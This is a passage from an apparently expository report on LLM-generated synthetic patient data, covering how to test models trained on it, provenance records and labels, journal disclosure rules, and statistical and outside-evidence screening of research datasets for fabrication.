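A developer who tests a model on synthetic patients may miss all of these problems, because the test data can have the same faults as the training data. Mitra, Druhl and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Generated Synthetic Data for Parole and Probation Detection*, measured how misleading such a test can be. The task was to tell from clinical notes whether US military veterans were on parole or probation, which affects their access to care. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the training examples. The researchers tested each system on 1,517 synthetic examples that experts had checked, and separately on 293 real notes from the Department of Veterans Affairs. The scores are F1 averaged over the three possible answers (parole, probation, or neither or unclear).

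| System | Synthetic test | Real test |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search that allows for negation | 61% | 78% |
| Clinical RoBERTa, a small language model | 96% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a larger language model | 96% | 81% |

The two trained models look equally good on synthetic examples, and far better than a keyword search. On real notes, Clinical RoBERTa is nearly useless and the keyword search performs much better. A hospital that had only the synthetic results could have chosen Clinical RoBERTa because it is smaller and cheaper to run.

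The synthetic examples were about 15 words long, while the real notes averaged 729 words. The researchers cut each real note into overlapping pieces, about 18 per note, and combined the answers. A model that was wrong about only 4% of pieces would make at least one error in about half of the notes. That may explain part of the fall, along with differences in wording. The test on real notes was also limited because they came from one health system, and the researchers had found many of them by searching for the words "parole" and "probation", which favours the keyword search.

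On the real notes, the synthetic data worked better as prompt examples for a much larger model than as training data. Llama 3.3 70B scored 80% with no examples and 87% with 30 synthetic examples in its prompt. The 87% was higher than the score of any model trained on the whole synthetic dataset. Llama 3.1 8B's results show that training on synthetic notes alone can work, but the task was fairly easy because clinicians usually name parole and probation explicitly.

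Few researchers run this check. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey, reports that almost every study in its field tests models on held-out synthetic data. There are still few strong results from models trained entirely on synthetic communication and tested on real communication.

In *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes*, Villagomez-Garcia, Martínez-Miranda and Rodríguez-González (2026) kept all synthetic text out of their test data. Only 11 of their 374 patients showed no suicidal behaviour. The researchers reserved all 11 for testing and trained on synthetic examples of such patients. Their chosen classifier recognized one of the 11. Most of the classifiers they tried did worse when trained on synthetic text alone than on the original notes.

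With 11 patients, one more correct answer would have raised the 9% to 18%, so the study cannot establish whether the synthetic text helped. Adding 500 synthetic patients to the test set would have made the figure much more stable, but it would have measured how well the classifier recognizes text GPT-4o generated to represent non-suicidal patients. It would also have made the need for more real patients less obvious.

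Synthetic cases can supplement a real test set. For example, pairs of notes that differ only in the patient's ethnicity can reveal bias that would not show up in a few hundred real notes. Developers should report these results separately and never average them with the results for real patients.

### Treatment effects and control groups

Estimating how well a treatment works is the most demanding use, because the result is the size of one relationship in the data. Decruyenaere and colleagues simulated patients with an age, a disease stage, a biomarker, a therapy and an outcome (death or survival), then trained generators on them. With 5,000 patients, the effect of the therapy on death was on average 3% too small in synthpop's data and 55% too small in data from a Bayesian network, another statistical method. The effect vanished in CTGAN's data. The researchers gave synthpop and the Bayesian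 network an advantage by specifying which variables influence which.

Language models have not passed such a test in the studies described so far. Momosaki and colleagues state that their one regression on hip-fracture data does not show that the data are useful for estimating treatment effects.

*Can synthetic data reproduce real-world findings in epidemiology?* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. For each original dataset, the researchers trained 100 generators and drew 20 synthetic datasets from each. They repeated the published analyses on all 2,000 and compared the results with the original ones. This shows how much chance in training and sampling can change an estimate, but the procedure requires a known result to compare against. Reproducing known effects makes a generator more credible, but it cannot confirm the effect of a new drug that nobody has yet tested on enough real patients.

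Some researchers make much stronger claims. Gutsche, Salameh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Allow for Smaller Sample Sizes in Chronic Urticaria Research?*, used synthpop's decision trees on a registry of 4,136 people with chronic hives. They calculated that a trial would need 150 patients, half of them on placebo. They reported that 38 real patients were enough to generate a synthetic group of 150, and concluded that both arms of a trial could be 75% smaller with "equivalent statistical power". Several of the researchers co-founded a start-up that develops generative algorithms.

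The evidence does not support that conclusion. The researchers compared the real and synthetic patients on sex, age, medication and two disease scores, and found no statistically significant differences at that sample size. As with the surgical data from GPT-4o, failing to find a difference does not prove similarity. The registry had no treatment or placebo arms, so the experiment did not estimate a treatment effect.

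By the correction formula, if such a trial turned 19 real patients in each arm into 75 synthetic ones, the true standard error would be √(1 + 75/19), or 2.2, times the naive one. If the drug did nothing, an analyst who treated the synthetic patients as real would still find a "significant" effect about 38% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. This assumes that the generator adds no errors of its own. An analysis of only the 38 real patients would detect the effect the trial was designed to detect a little under half the time, well short of the 80% the researchers wanted.

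If the control group were generated from the whole registry, the formula would give √(1 + 75/4,136), an increase of less than 1%, because the 75 synthetic patients would be based on thousands of real ones. But nobody assigned those real patients to the control group at random. People in a registry may be less ill than trial volunteers, receive different care or report their symptoms less often, and more data cannot remove such differences. A control group that a language model writes from published averages has the same problem, with even less to check it against. If the invented patients recover more slowly than real ones would have, a useless drug will seem to work, and people will take it instead of one that works.

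## Disclosing that data are synthetic

Analysts can follow a rule against estimating treatment effects from synthetic data only if they know the data are synthetic. If the file also states how many real patients it was built from, they can widen the margin of error accordingly. Peer reviewers who know the data are synthetic would ask whether the study's model had been tested on real patients. Anyone pooling the results of several trials would exclude the study, so that synthetic patients are not counted as participants.

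If synthetic data were labelled, a clinician who found a leftover test record in a live hospital system would know not to act on its potassium result. Patients could ask whether a diagnostic tool had been tested on real people. Developers of later models could limit the share of synthetic text in their training data, because rare findings disappeared when He and colleagues trained models repeatedly on such text.

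The clinician needs only the word "synthetic" in a place where it is hard to miss. The analyst needs a full provenance record.

### What a provenance record should contain

| Entry | Why a user needs it |
|---|---|
| Model and exact version | Faults differ between versions, and someone may discover one later |
| Date | Companies update models without renaming them |
| Full prompt | Agreement with figures in the prompt is not evidence of accuracy |
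| Inputs and their source | They determine which real patients the data can represent, and whether anyone's records could leak |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and seed | They affect how much patients vary and whether others can repeat the work |
| Number of generations, and how the maker chose among them | The best of 20 tables may owe its good scores to luck |
| Code execution | Values drawn by a program have different faults from values the model wrote itself |
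| Edits | Deleting invalid rows can skew the remaining ones |
| Checks, with results | Users may be unable to repeat them without real records |
| Known failures | Users can avoid the affected variables |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | A file made for testing software may reach someone who wants to study a treatment |

Researchers often leave out basic details about the language model they used. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* covers 246 studies in radiology. All named the model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version, 35.8% the date of access and 41.1% the full prompt. Such a study may be impossible to rerun once the company withdraws the model.

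According to the systematic review *Methods for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data*, reliable conclusions probably require tens or hundreds of generated datasets, but only one study in ten used more than one.

The maker's own checks may also be the only ones anyone runs. Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, screened 500 publications and found none that re-evaluated a published synthetic health table on outside data.

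*Synthetic Data for Sharing and Exploration in High-Performance Sport* recommends giving users the model that generated the data, along with its code, so that they can work out which variables they can properly analyse. Researchers who generate data with a commercial language model cannot share the model itself, so users have to rely more on the prompt and the list of known failures to work this out.

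If the prompt contains rows of real patients' data, publishing it in full exposes that data. The public record should then describe the rows instead of reproducing them, and the institution should keep the original prompt under the same protection as the patient records.

### A disclosure for the hip-fracture data

Momosaki and colleagues published most of the facts needed for a provenance record. The disclosure below uses those facts to describe the Gemini 3.8 Flash table, one of their three. Capitals mark what they did not or could not establish.

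> These 1,000 records are synthetic and describe invented patients with hip fractures. Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) generated them through its web chat interface on 13 September 2026; the build number is not stated. The full prompt is in the study's supplement. It gave the model variable names, codes and summary figures for 12 variables, drawn from 1,000 real stays in Japanese hospitals between January and September 2025, but no patient records or correlations. JMDC, the company that maintains the source database, approved sending the summary figures but has not authorized sharing the synthetic data with third parties. The sampling settings are unknown, and the interface gave users no control over randomness. The researchers did not ask the model to run code, but the service may have run computations that users cannot see. They generated the table once and did not edit it. They found no violations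 of permitted values, timing or billing limits, compared averages, distributions and correlations with the real data, and ran one prediction task. They did not test the risk of identifying real patients or how much the output varies between generations. Too many of the invented patients are completely dependent when admitted. Patients who function better at discharge have slightly shorter stays, whereas in the real data they have slightly longer ones. Predictions learned from this table are less accurate than those learned from real records. The data may be used for developing analysis code and teaching, but not for estimating effects, predicting outcomes, comparing subgroups or patient care.

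The inputs entry also needs a sentence on the patients missing from the real sample. Besides incomplete records, the researchers excluded 512 stays that ended in death, 764 without inpatient rehabilitation and 1,518 without the relevant surgery. A reader who assumed the table covered all hip fracture patients would wrongly conclude that none die in hospital. The sample's average body mass index also differed from that of all the complete records by 0.14 standard deviations, a larger imbalance than any variable showed in 1,000 simulated random samples. Even a perfect copy of the sample would therefore slightly misrepresent the complete records.

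### How labels get lost

*Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026), a paper about teaching machine learning to beginners, prints part of a table of stroke patients that has a column headed "survival_3_months_post_stroke". The values in that column are synthetic, but only the caption identifies them as synthetic. Anyone who copies the table without its caption gets what looks like real three-month follow-up data. Putting "synthetic" in the column heading would have prevented this. A label on each row would not be precise enough, because only some of the columns are synthetic.

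Labels also disappear in routine data work. An analyst who merges two hospitals' tables often keeps only the columns that both have, which drops a "synthetic" column because tables of real patients rarely include one. Exporting a spreadsheet to CSV, a plain-text format, keeps the cells of one sheet and discards comments, colours and any separate sheet of notes. A program that scrapes a website for training data may save the table but not the warning above it.

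| Remedy | What it survives | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag on every row | Sorting, deleting rows, export to CSV | Dropping the column, or reducing the rows to averages |
| Prefix in the patient number, such as SYN-0417 | The same, and merging if the analyst keeps the numbers | Renumbering the patients |
| File metadata | Copying or renaming the file | Export to CSV, or pasting rows into another file |
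| Repository tag | Changes to the file, for people who return to the repository page | Downloading, re-uploading or scraping the file alone |
| Watermark in numbers | Loss of every visible label, sorting, deleting some rows | Rounding, changing units, mixing with much real data |
| Watermark in text | Copying as plain text, and long excerpts | Rewriting, translation, extracting codes from the notes |

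The row flag is the best default because it is easy to add and anyone can read it. It should contain the word "synthetic" and an identifier that links to the provenance record. In a merged file, every real row should be flagged "real", since a blank could mean "real" or "unknown".

Developers should keep the synthetic-data flag in the file but exclude it from the predictors. If they added synthetic patients mainly to increase the number with a rare disease, a classifier trained with the flag can learn to associate it with the disease.

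A watermark is a hidden pattern in the data values. To mark a table, the generator can use a secret key to divide each variable's range into many narrow bands, label a random half of them "green", and nudge some values into green bands. In an unmarked table, about half of the values fall in green bands by chance. If 600 out of 1,000 do, the excess of 100 is about six standard deviations, since one standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. Chance is therefore an implausible explanation.

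If someone mixes those 1,000 values with 9,000 real ones, the expected excess is still 100, but the standard deviation rises to 50. About one unmarked file in 44 would have an excess that large, so the test can no longer establish whether a file contains marked values. Variables with few permitted values, such as the Barthel Index, also leave little room for marking.

For text, the model can add a watermark by favouring a secret set of words whenever several would fit. This has to happen during generation, so a researcher who uses a commercial chat service can add a watermark only if the service offers it. Short notes contain too few word choices for reliable detection. In both cases, finding the watermark requires the key or a detection service, and a missing watermark does not prove that data are real.

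The reliability of a repository tag depends on the repository's rules. When researchers complained to the data-sharing site Kaggle about stroke and diabetes datasets with no documented origin, Kaggle replied that the datasets breached no policy, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. In July 2026, a preprint still justified using the stroke data on the grounds that it was "widely adopted", as reported in Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026).

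A contract can prevent some of these losses. *Governance considerations for the use of synthetic data* (Warren, 2024) describes a British lung cancer project whose researchers suggested releasing synthetic records only to verified researchers who sign an agreement not to share the data or link them with other datasets. Such an agreement would rule out many of the merges in which labels are lost, but it binds only those who sign it and is excessive for a harmless teaching file.

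### Journal and reporting rules

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, ICMJE (2026), added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI to produce the work. Authors who did should describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the paper. Failure to disclose may count as misconduct. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that users should name the tool and its purpose. These rules cover synthetic datasets only in general terms, and in them ICMJE doesn't ask for the prompt, the number of generations or a label in the data file.

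The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, similarly said in 2023 that authors who use AI to collect or analyse data should state in the methods section which tool they used and how. Some journals demand more. PJOHNS, a Philippine ear, nose and throat journal, asks in its policy *Use of Artificial Intelligence* for the full prompt, the tool's version, and the date and time of the query. It also requires authors who use AI for analytical work to mention it in the abstract, which is sensible because many readers read only the abstract.

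TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for health research with language models, has the most detailed requirements for describing the model itself. In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) ask for the model's version, the last date of its training, the prompts, and settings such as temperature and seed. Evaluation studies of closed models should also give the date of use. If a company has not published a detail, authors can state that it is unavailable, as in the disclosure above. But the checklist has no item for generated patient records, so authors could comply fully without stating which rows are synthetic or what those rows should not be used for.

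Castagno and colleagues propose TRUST-SD, a checklist for synthetic health tables. Its seven domains are intended use, source data, generation method, utility, privacy, fairness and regulation. They derived it from gaps in 37 studies, only four of which stated whether the synthetic data would replace the real records permanently or stand in for them until researchers could get access. TRUST-SD comes closest to a standard for provenance records, but it is preliminary. It has not yet gone through a formal consensus process, and the review behind it excluded clinical notes.

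Other groups are writing guidance for organizations that release such data. In Australia, a community of practice published SynD's *Draft Synthetic Health Data Governance Framework* in March 2026. In Britain, *The UK Synthetic Data Community Group* describes five principles developed with more than 140 people, including members of the public. *Guiding principles for the provision of synthetic data* (Oliver, 2026) sets out steps for planning, creating, validating and releasing a dataset, starting with data that carry little risk of disclosure.

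A broader standard is in consultation, with COPE's support. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) proposes that authors disclose AI use if a reviewer or reader would reasonably need to know about it to judge the work. Generating synthetic patients meets that test, and "data creation" is one of the draft's 18 categories. For now, the standard would apply only to peer-reviewed articles, on the grounds that agreement about those is hard enough. It would not cover the data file, which can circulate for years among people who never see the article.

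Another option in the draft is to require a statement from authors who did not use AI in any substantial way. At present, when a paper doesn't mention AI, its authors may have used none, thought their use too minor to report, concealed it or never considered the question. Repositories could similarly require every uploader to declare whether any rows or columns are synthetic. Uploaders could still lie, but a false declaration is easier to act on than an empty field.

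### Whether disclosure is enough

A fair objection to disclosure is that it lets authors shift the risk of errors to readers. A team could generate a poor dataset, label it "synthetic, for research only", publish a claim based on it and leave others to find the errors, which is hard for readers to do. In the hip-fracture study, for example, the data agreement prevents the researchers from releasing the real records or the synthetic tables, so outsiders have the prompt and the analysis code but no data to run the code on.

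John Benjamins' *AI Policy* (2026) states that faking data remains unethical whatever the authors disclose. Honestly labelled synthetic data are not fake in that sense, but disclosing their origin in the methods section does not validate conclusions drawn from them, such as a treatment effect estimated from invented patients.

The people who made the data should therefore run the checks, since they have the prompt and are the most likely to have access to real patients. Weaver and colleagues give examples of statements that name who checked what and against which source. Such statements are far more useful than a sentence accepting "full responsibility". They also report the objection that this documentation would be too much work. That is true for 70 invented patients in a software test, where a flag with two lines of explanation is enough. For a dataset that will train a clinical tool,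 documenting the checks takes much less work than each hospital would need to find the same faults.

A long disclosure can also shift the risk if the worst failure is buried in a supplement. That failure should appear at the top of the record, beside the permitted uses. Editors can then compare the paper's conclusions with the prohibited uses and reject any claim that relies on one, even if the disclosure is complete.

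## Screening research datasets for undisclosed fabrication

An author who wants invented patients to pass for real ones will not label them as synthetic, whatever the disclosure rules require, so an editor or integrity officer has to judge the spreadsheet without a label. Synthetic rows can also lose their label and reach a journal by accident.

### The 2023 keratoconus dataset

In November 2023, a group led by the Italian ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare showed in JAMA Ophthalmology how easily a language model could invent a clinical trial. They used GPT-4, with a tool that runs data-analysis code, to fabricate a comparison of two corneal transplant operations for keratoconus, a disease in which the cornea thins and bulges. GPT-4 produced records for 160 men and 140 women, and the results favoured one operation, as the researchers had requested. A real trial with 77 participants had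 found in 2010 that the two operations gave similar results for up to two years, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024).

Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and his colleague Zewen Lu examined the data at the request of the journal Nature. Many patients' names did not match their recorded sex. Too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and the results of eye tests before surgery did not correlate with those after it.

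Matthias Wjst obtained the same dataset and listed seven flaws in a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* No values were missing, some operations took place at weekends, and a suspicious number of patients were 17 years old. Wjst concluded that a credible dataset is much harder to generate than Nature's report had suggested.

Wjst and the Manchester reviewers disagreed about the missing correlation. Wjst did not expect vision before surgery to correlate strongly with vision afterwards, perhaps because a transplant replaces the damaged tissue. Records of real patients who had these operations would show how strongly the two correlate, and an editor who relies on a correlation check needs to compare the dataset with such records.

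### The 2025 follow-up

Wjst then joined Giannaccare's group for a larger test, reported in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4o invent data for three fictional studies of eye treatments. The first 12 datasets, which they call unrefined, showed 103 signs of fabrication in 304 tests (33.9%). They then built a customized version of the model to avoid such signs. Its 12 refined datasets showed 14 signs in 304 tests (4.6%), and four of these datasets passed as authentic.

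The number of signs fell by 86%. The abstract describes the reduction as "29.3%", but that is the difference in percentage points.

A rate of 4.6% is also close to what genuine data could produce. If every test wrongly flagged genuine data 5% of the time, 304 tests would produce about 15 false signs of fabrication. The comparison is rough because some errors, such as a wrongly calculated age, should be rare in genuine data.

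Journals could not run all of these tests, because researchers normally remove names and birth dates before they share patient data. Without these details, reviewers cannot compare names with sex or recalculate ages. Those two checks produced 21 of the 103 signs in the unrefined datasets, so real reviewers might have found even these datasets harder to recognize.

However, the datasets were deliberately simple, as Igiogbe (2026) points out in *Can AI learn to fake a clinical trial?*, and the researchers helped decide how the variables should be distributed. A real trial may have dozens of biological variables and several hospitals, so a fabricator would have many more relationships to get right. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may handle more variables.

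### Why honest data can fail the checks

| Check | Suspicious sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Digit patterns | Some last digits are far too common | Staff rounded the readings, or the scale moves in steps |
| Dates | Routine visits fall on weekends | Someone shifted the dates to protect privacy |
| Correlations | Related measurements vary independently | The study was small or admitted only similar patients |
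| Distribution shape | Values vary too little, pile up at one point or are never missing | Entry criteria, a coarse instrument or data cleaning |
| Baseline balance | Randomized groups are too alike or too different | The variables are correlated or skewed |

The last digit of a precise measurement should be close to random. Among 300 patients, about 60 should have ages that end in 7 or 8, with a standard deviation of about seven, so 90 such ages would be very hard to explain by chance. But genuine data can also have uneven last digits, because a nurse who reads a manual blood pressure gauge may round to the nearest ten, and every Barthel score ends in 0 or 5.

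Benford's law describes how often each first digit appears. In suitable datasets, about 30% of values begin with 1 and only 5% with 9. Some variables do not follow the law. Nearly all adults are between 100 and 199 cm tall, for example, so almost all genuine heights in centimetres begin with 1 and would fail the test.

De-identification can create suspicious dates when it shifts them, as WashU does in its de-identified records. If a hospital moves each patient's dates by a random number of days, about two sevenths of the visits will appear to fall on a weekend. Weekends also differ between countries, so a weekend check written for London would wrongly flag Sunday clinics in Cairo.

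Correlations are unreliable in small studies. If the true correlation is 0.3, about one in five studies of 20 patients will find a correlation below 0.1. The measures used to compare synthetic tables with real ones also work for screening, provided the editor has data from comparable real patients.

A real dataset can have no missing values if someone has already cleaned it. The real hip-fracture sample that Momosaki and colleagues used had none because they had removed the incomplete records. Wjst considered it impossible for a real dataset to have no missing values, which is too strict for cleaned files.

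Checks of baseline balance apply only to randomized trials, where chance decides which treatment each patient receives. Any difference between the groups before treatment should therefore be due to chance. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables* describes a widely used method developed by the British anaesthetist John Carlisle. It calculates a p-value for each baseline difference and combines them into one. Across many trials with genuine data, the combined values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A value very close to 0 or 1 means that the groups are suspiciously different or suspiciously alike.

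The method assumes that the variables are independent, but tall patients tend to be heavy, so a chance difference in height usually comes with one in weight. The test then counts the same chance difference twice. If k scores have an average correlation of r, the variance of the combined score is 1 + (k − 1)r times what it would be if the scores were independent. With five scores and an average correlation of 0.25, the variance doubles, and a test designed to flag 5% of genuine trials flags about 17%.

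*Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values* examines one cause of false alarms. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* reports that they can also come from yes-or-no variables in very small trials and from skewed variables, such as length of stay, in large ones. Checking baseline data is still useful for deciding which trials to examine. *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials* describes a case in which suspicious baseline values led to an accusation that investigators later confirmed.

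### The Anaesthesia audit

Journals received false patient data long before language models could write them. Carlisle, an editor at the journal Anaesthesia, examined all 526 randomized trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, reports much more false data where authors had supplied a spreadsheet of individual patients:

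| | Trials | False data | "Zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient-level data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

A "zombie" was a trial with flaws so serious that Carlisle thought a journal would have to retract it.

These figures do not give the rate of fraud in medical research. At first, Carlisle requested spreadsheets mainly for trials that already looked suspicious. From 2019, the journal requested them routinely for trials from seven countries that submitted many, including China, Egypt and Japan. "False data" also included wrong calculations, and a trial could be a "zombie" because its authors were incompetent. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) overstate Carlisle's finding in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* when they cite the 26% as the share of trials with fabricated data.

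The audit also tested the baseline method. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had unremarkable baseline values, so an editor who requested spreadsheets only after a suspicious baseline result would have missed most of them. Carlisle found false data in only about half of the 25 trials with very unlikely baseline values (a combined p-value below 0.01).

Many fabricators were careless. One trial reported 32 percentages, all based on even numbers of patients. If odd and even numbers were equally likely and the results were independent, the chance would be about one in four billion. Another trial's spreadsheet, with 536 rows and 91 columns, contained copied blocks that Carlisle could see only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. The journal had already published the trial when Carlisle began checking the file, which took more than 24 hours.

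In *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, an editorial about the audit, Ioannidis (2020) warns that the audit caught only obvious manipulation and that skilled fabricators would escape. Ioannidis also notes that nobody measured whether a second reviewer would have agreed with Carlisle. Language models make it easier for fabricators to escape detection. Copying saves a person the work of inventing hundreds of rows, but a model can easily write new ones, so copied blocks may become a less common sign of fabrication.

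### How many flagged datasets are fabricated

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 patient-level datasets, of which 50 (5%) are fabricated. If screening detects eight of every 12 fabricated datasets, as it did with the refined datasets, it will flag about 33 of the 50 and miss about 17. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 950 genuine datasets, there will be about 48 false alarms. Only about 41% of the 81 flagged datasets will be fabricated.

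The result depends heavily on how common fabrication is:

| Share fabricated | True alarms | False alarms | Flagged datasets that are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 50 | 12% |
| 5% | 33 | 48 | 41% |
| 20% | 133 | 40 | 77% |

Both rates are uncertain. With only 12 refined datasets, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 39% to 86%. The 5% false-alarm rate is assumed, because all 24 datasets in the study by Taloni and colleagues were fabricated. It may well be too low, since the researchers ran about 25 tests per dataset. If each test wrongly flags 5% of honest datasets, the tests are independent and one failure is enough to flag a dataset, screening will flag 72% of honest datasets. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each test could have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.2%, and tests that strict would miss more fabrication.

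Detection rates can also fall when a new model appears. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) trained a program to recognize papers with invented results tables, using language technology papers written by people and by GPT-4o. At a setting that wrongly flagged about 5% of human papers, the program caught 93% of the GPT-4o papers but only 22% of those from GPT-5.2. The test used summary tables rather than patient records, and the program had not been trained on GPT-5.2's output, so retraining might help. But a journal will rarely know which model a fabricator used. In the example above, a detection rate of 22% would produce 11 true alarms and 48 false ones.

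Larger submissions may be harder to fake. *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (Frolov and Kravchenko, 2026) reports that ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 produced convincing physics data for single figures but could not keep long series of measurements consistent. The researchers therefore recommend that authors share large volumes of primary data. In medicine, this would mean sharing the original laboratory files and the data from every visit as well as the final table. Large submissions may become easier to fake as models improve.

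### Evidence outside the dataset

The Second European Stroke Prevention Study, a trial from the 1990s, shows how statistical screening and outside evidence can be used together. It enrolled 7,040 patients at 60 centres in 13 countries. One centre, in the Dutch town of Almelo, reported 438 participants. According to Igiogbe, a court later confirmed that at least 349 of them had never taken part. The neurologist in charge had used the identities of real patients from his clinic.

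Researchers went back to the trial's database in 2021 and ran 838 statistical tests on each centre. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* reports a result for the Almelo centre that would occur by chance about once in 14,000 times. Its patients' measurements varied too little, and none had reported a minor side effect, although one of the drugs is known to cause headaches. The tests would have flagged the centre when it had submitted only about a quarter of its data, 13 months before the trial's organizers became suspicious.

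Yet Almelo was only the second most unusual centre. The most unusual was honest and had recruited particularly old and ill patients, so the two centres' scores could not distinguish fraud from an unusual clinic. The proof of fraud at Almelo came from interviews with patients and from blood samples, which were a mixture of blood from a few people.

This kind of monitoring needs several centres to compare. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* describes methods for finding a site whose distributions or correlations differ from the others'. These methods would not have helped with the worst submissions to *Anaesthesia*. In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) studied 209 trials from the last year of Carlisle's audit, and all 35 that they call problematic were single-centre trials.

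| Evidence | What it can establish | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | When the authors announced the trial, and what they planned | It doesn't prove that the trial took place |
| Ethics approval | A committee approved the study | It doesn't prove that anyone took part |
| Source records | The patients exist and had these results | They are confidential, so the hospital or a regulator has to check them |
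| Audit trail | Who entered or changed each value, and when | A plain spreadsheet has none |
| Site visit | Patients, staff and stored samples match the data | It is slow, and most journals cannot arrange one |

Trial registration is the easiest check and the weakest. Of the 35 problematic trials, 33 (94%) were registered, compared with 93% of the rest, which is unsurprising because the journal Anaesthesia considers only registered trials. A missing entry is still a good reason to ask questions, and editors can compare an existing entry with the paper. Problematic trials matched their registered main outcome less often (69% against 82%), although the difference could be due to chance.

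An editor should confirm ethics approval with the committee itself, because an author can forge an approval letter. This does not always work, as Anaesthesia's editors found when they spent many hours trying to contact committees and regulators abroad, without success.

Source records are much stronger evidence, and checking them for a small random sample of patients can be enough. In Almelo, about 80% of the patients had never taken part. If an inspector had picked five at random, the chance of all five being genuine would have been about one in 3,000. If only 10% of the patients in a dataset are invented, the inspector needs to check 22 to have a 90% chance of finding an invented one. The inspector has to choose the patients, because an author who chose them could pick real ones.

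Small changes to real data are harder to find. In June 2026, the New England Journal of Medicine retracted a 2021 trial of Tavneos, a drug for a rare disease of the blood vessels. The US Food and Drug Administration had found that someone altered the results of nine patients and that some researchers knew who had received the drug, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*. The case did not involve AI. Altering nine patients' results would barely change the digits or correlations in a large dataset. In a trial of 300 patients, a random check of 22 records would include at least one of the nine only about half the time. An audit trail that records every change could lead an inspector to the altered results.

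### What a flag justifies

A flag justifies a closer look and a request for more evidence, but not an accusation, because in the 5% example a flagged dataset is still more likely to be genuine than fabricated. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) take the same position in *INSPECT-SR*. Their tool guides reviewers through up to 21 checks on a published trial, and they state that it is not a diagnostic test for fraud. They set no threshold of failed checks for rejecting a trial, and they recommend asking the trial's authors about anything unclear.

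The editor should first ask how the authors prepared the file, since rounding, shifted dates and deleted records explain many oddities. A journal that does not yet have patient-level data should request them for every trial, so that the request implies no suspicion. *Anaesthesia* did this in 2023 and 2024 and received data for 59 of 68 trials (Bramley 2025, *Ask, and it shall be given you*). In six trials, the researchers found errors in their own papers after the request, and one group withdrew its paper without sending any data. A refusal is not proof of fraud, as one group cited ethical concerns.

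The editor can also ask which authors have seen the original data. Many journals already require a signed statement that authors "had full access to all the data in the study" (Retraction Watch, *The uncomfortable truth an explosion of papers reveals about authors’ access*, 2026). In 2020, journals retracted two COVID-19 papers because all but one of the authors could not access the patient data held by a company called Surgisphere.

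If the answers do not resolve the problem, the editor should ask the authors' institution to check a sample of source records. Meanwhile, the journal can decline to publish because it could not verify the data, without judging anyone's honesty. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that readers mainly need to know whether a paper is reliable, and that only an investigation can establish whether unreliable data come from error or fraud. The paper is also cautious about trials that pass, and objects to an earlier study's suggestion that readers could generally assume a group of spine surgery trials was genuine because their baseline values looked normal.

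Checking takes time that journals may not have. Carlisle spent an average of three hours on each trial with a spreadsheet, so 1,000 datasets would take 3,000 hours, well over a year's work for one person. *Scientific slop* describes how plausible data are easy to generate but slow to verify, and how verification may require raw files or biological samples. Automated checks can help editors decide where to spend those hours, but editors should also send some randomly chosen submissions for a full check, because fabricated datasets that pass the automated checks would otherwise never get one.

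Rejection alone does not keep a flawed trial out of the literature. Journals later published 24 of the trials in which Carlisle had found false data, including 15 "zombies". Confidentiality rules prevented Anaesthesia from warning other journals before publication, and universities were often slow to investigate. An editor who rejects a dataset over unresolved concerns should therefore report them to the institution in writing, with the tests and their results, so that someone with access to the patients' records can investigate.

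## Laws and governance frameworks for medical AI

Regulators can keep a medical AI product off the market. Most laws on medical AI start to apply when someone sells a system or puts it into use.

Suppose a supplier develops a score that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs and blood tests. It has 30,000 real admission records from Spanish hospitals, but only 150 are for pregnant women. Pregnancy raises the heart rate and the white blood cell count, which are also signs of sepsis, so the score could easily be wrong for pregnant women. The supplier gives summary figures for the 150 women to a language model and has it write 2,000 more records of pregnant women. Synthetic records now make up 6% of the training data, but 93% of the records for pregnant women. The supplier wants to sell the score in the EU, Britain and the United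 States.

### The EU's two laws and their dates

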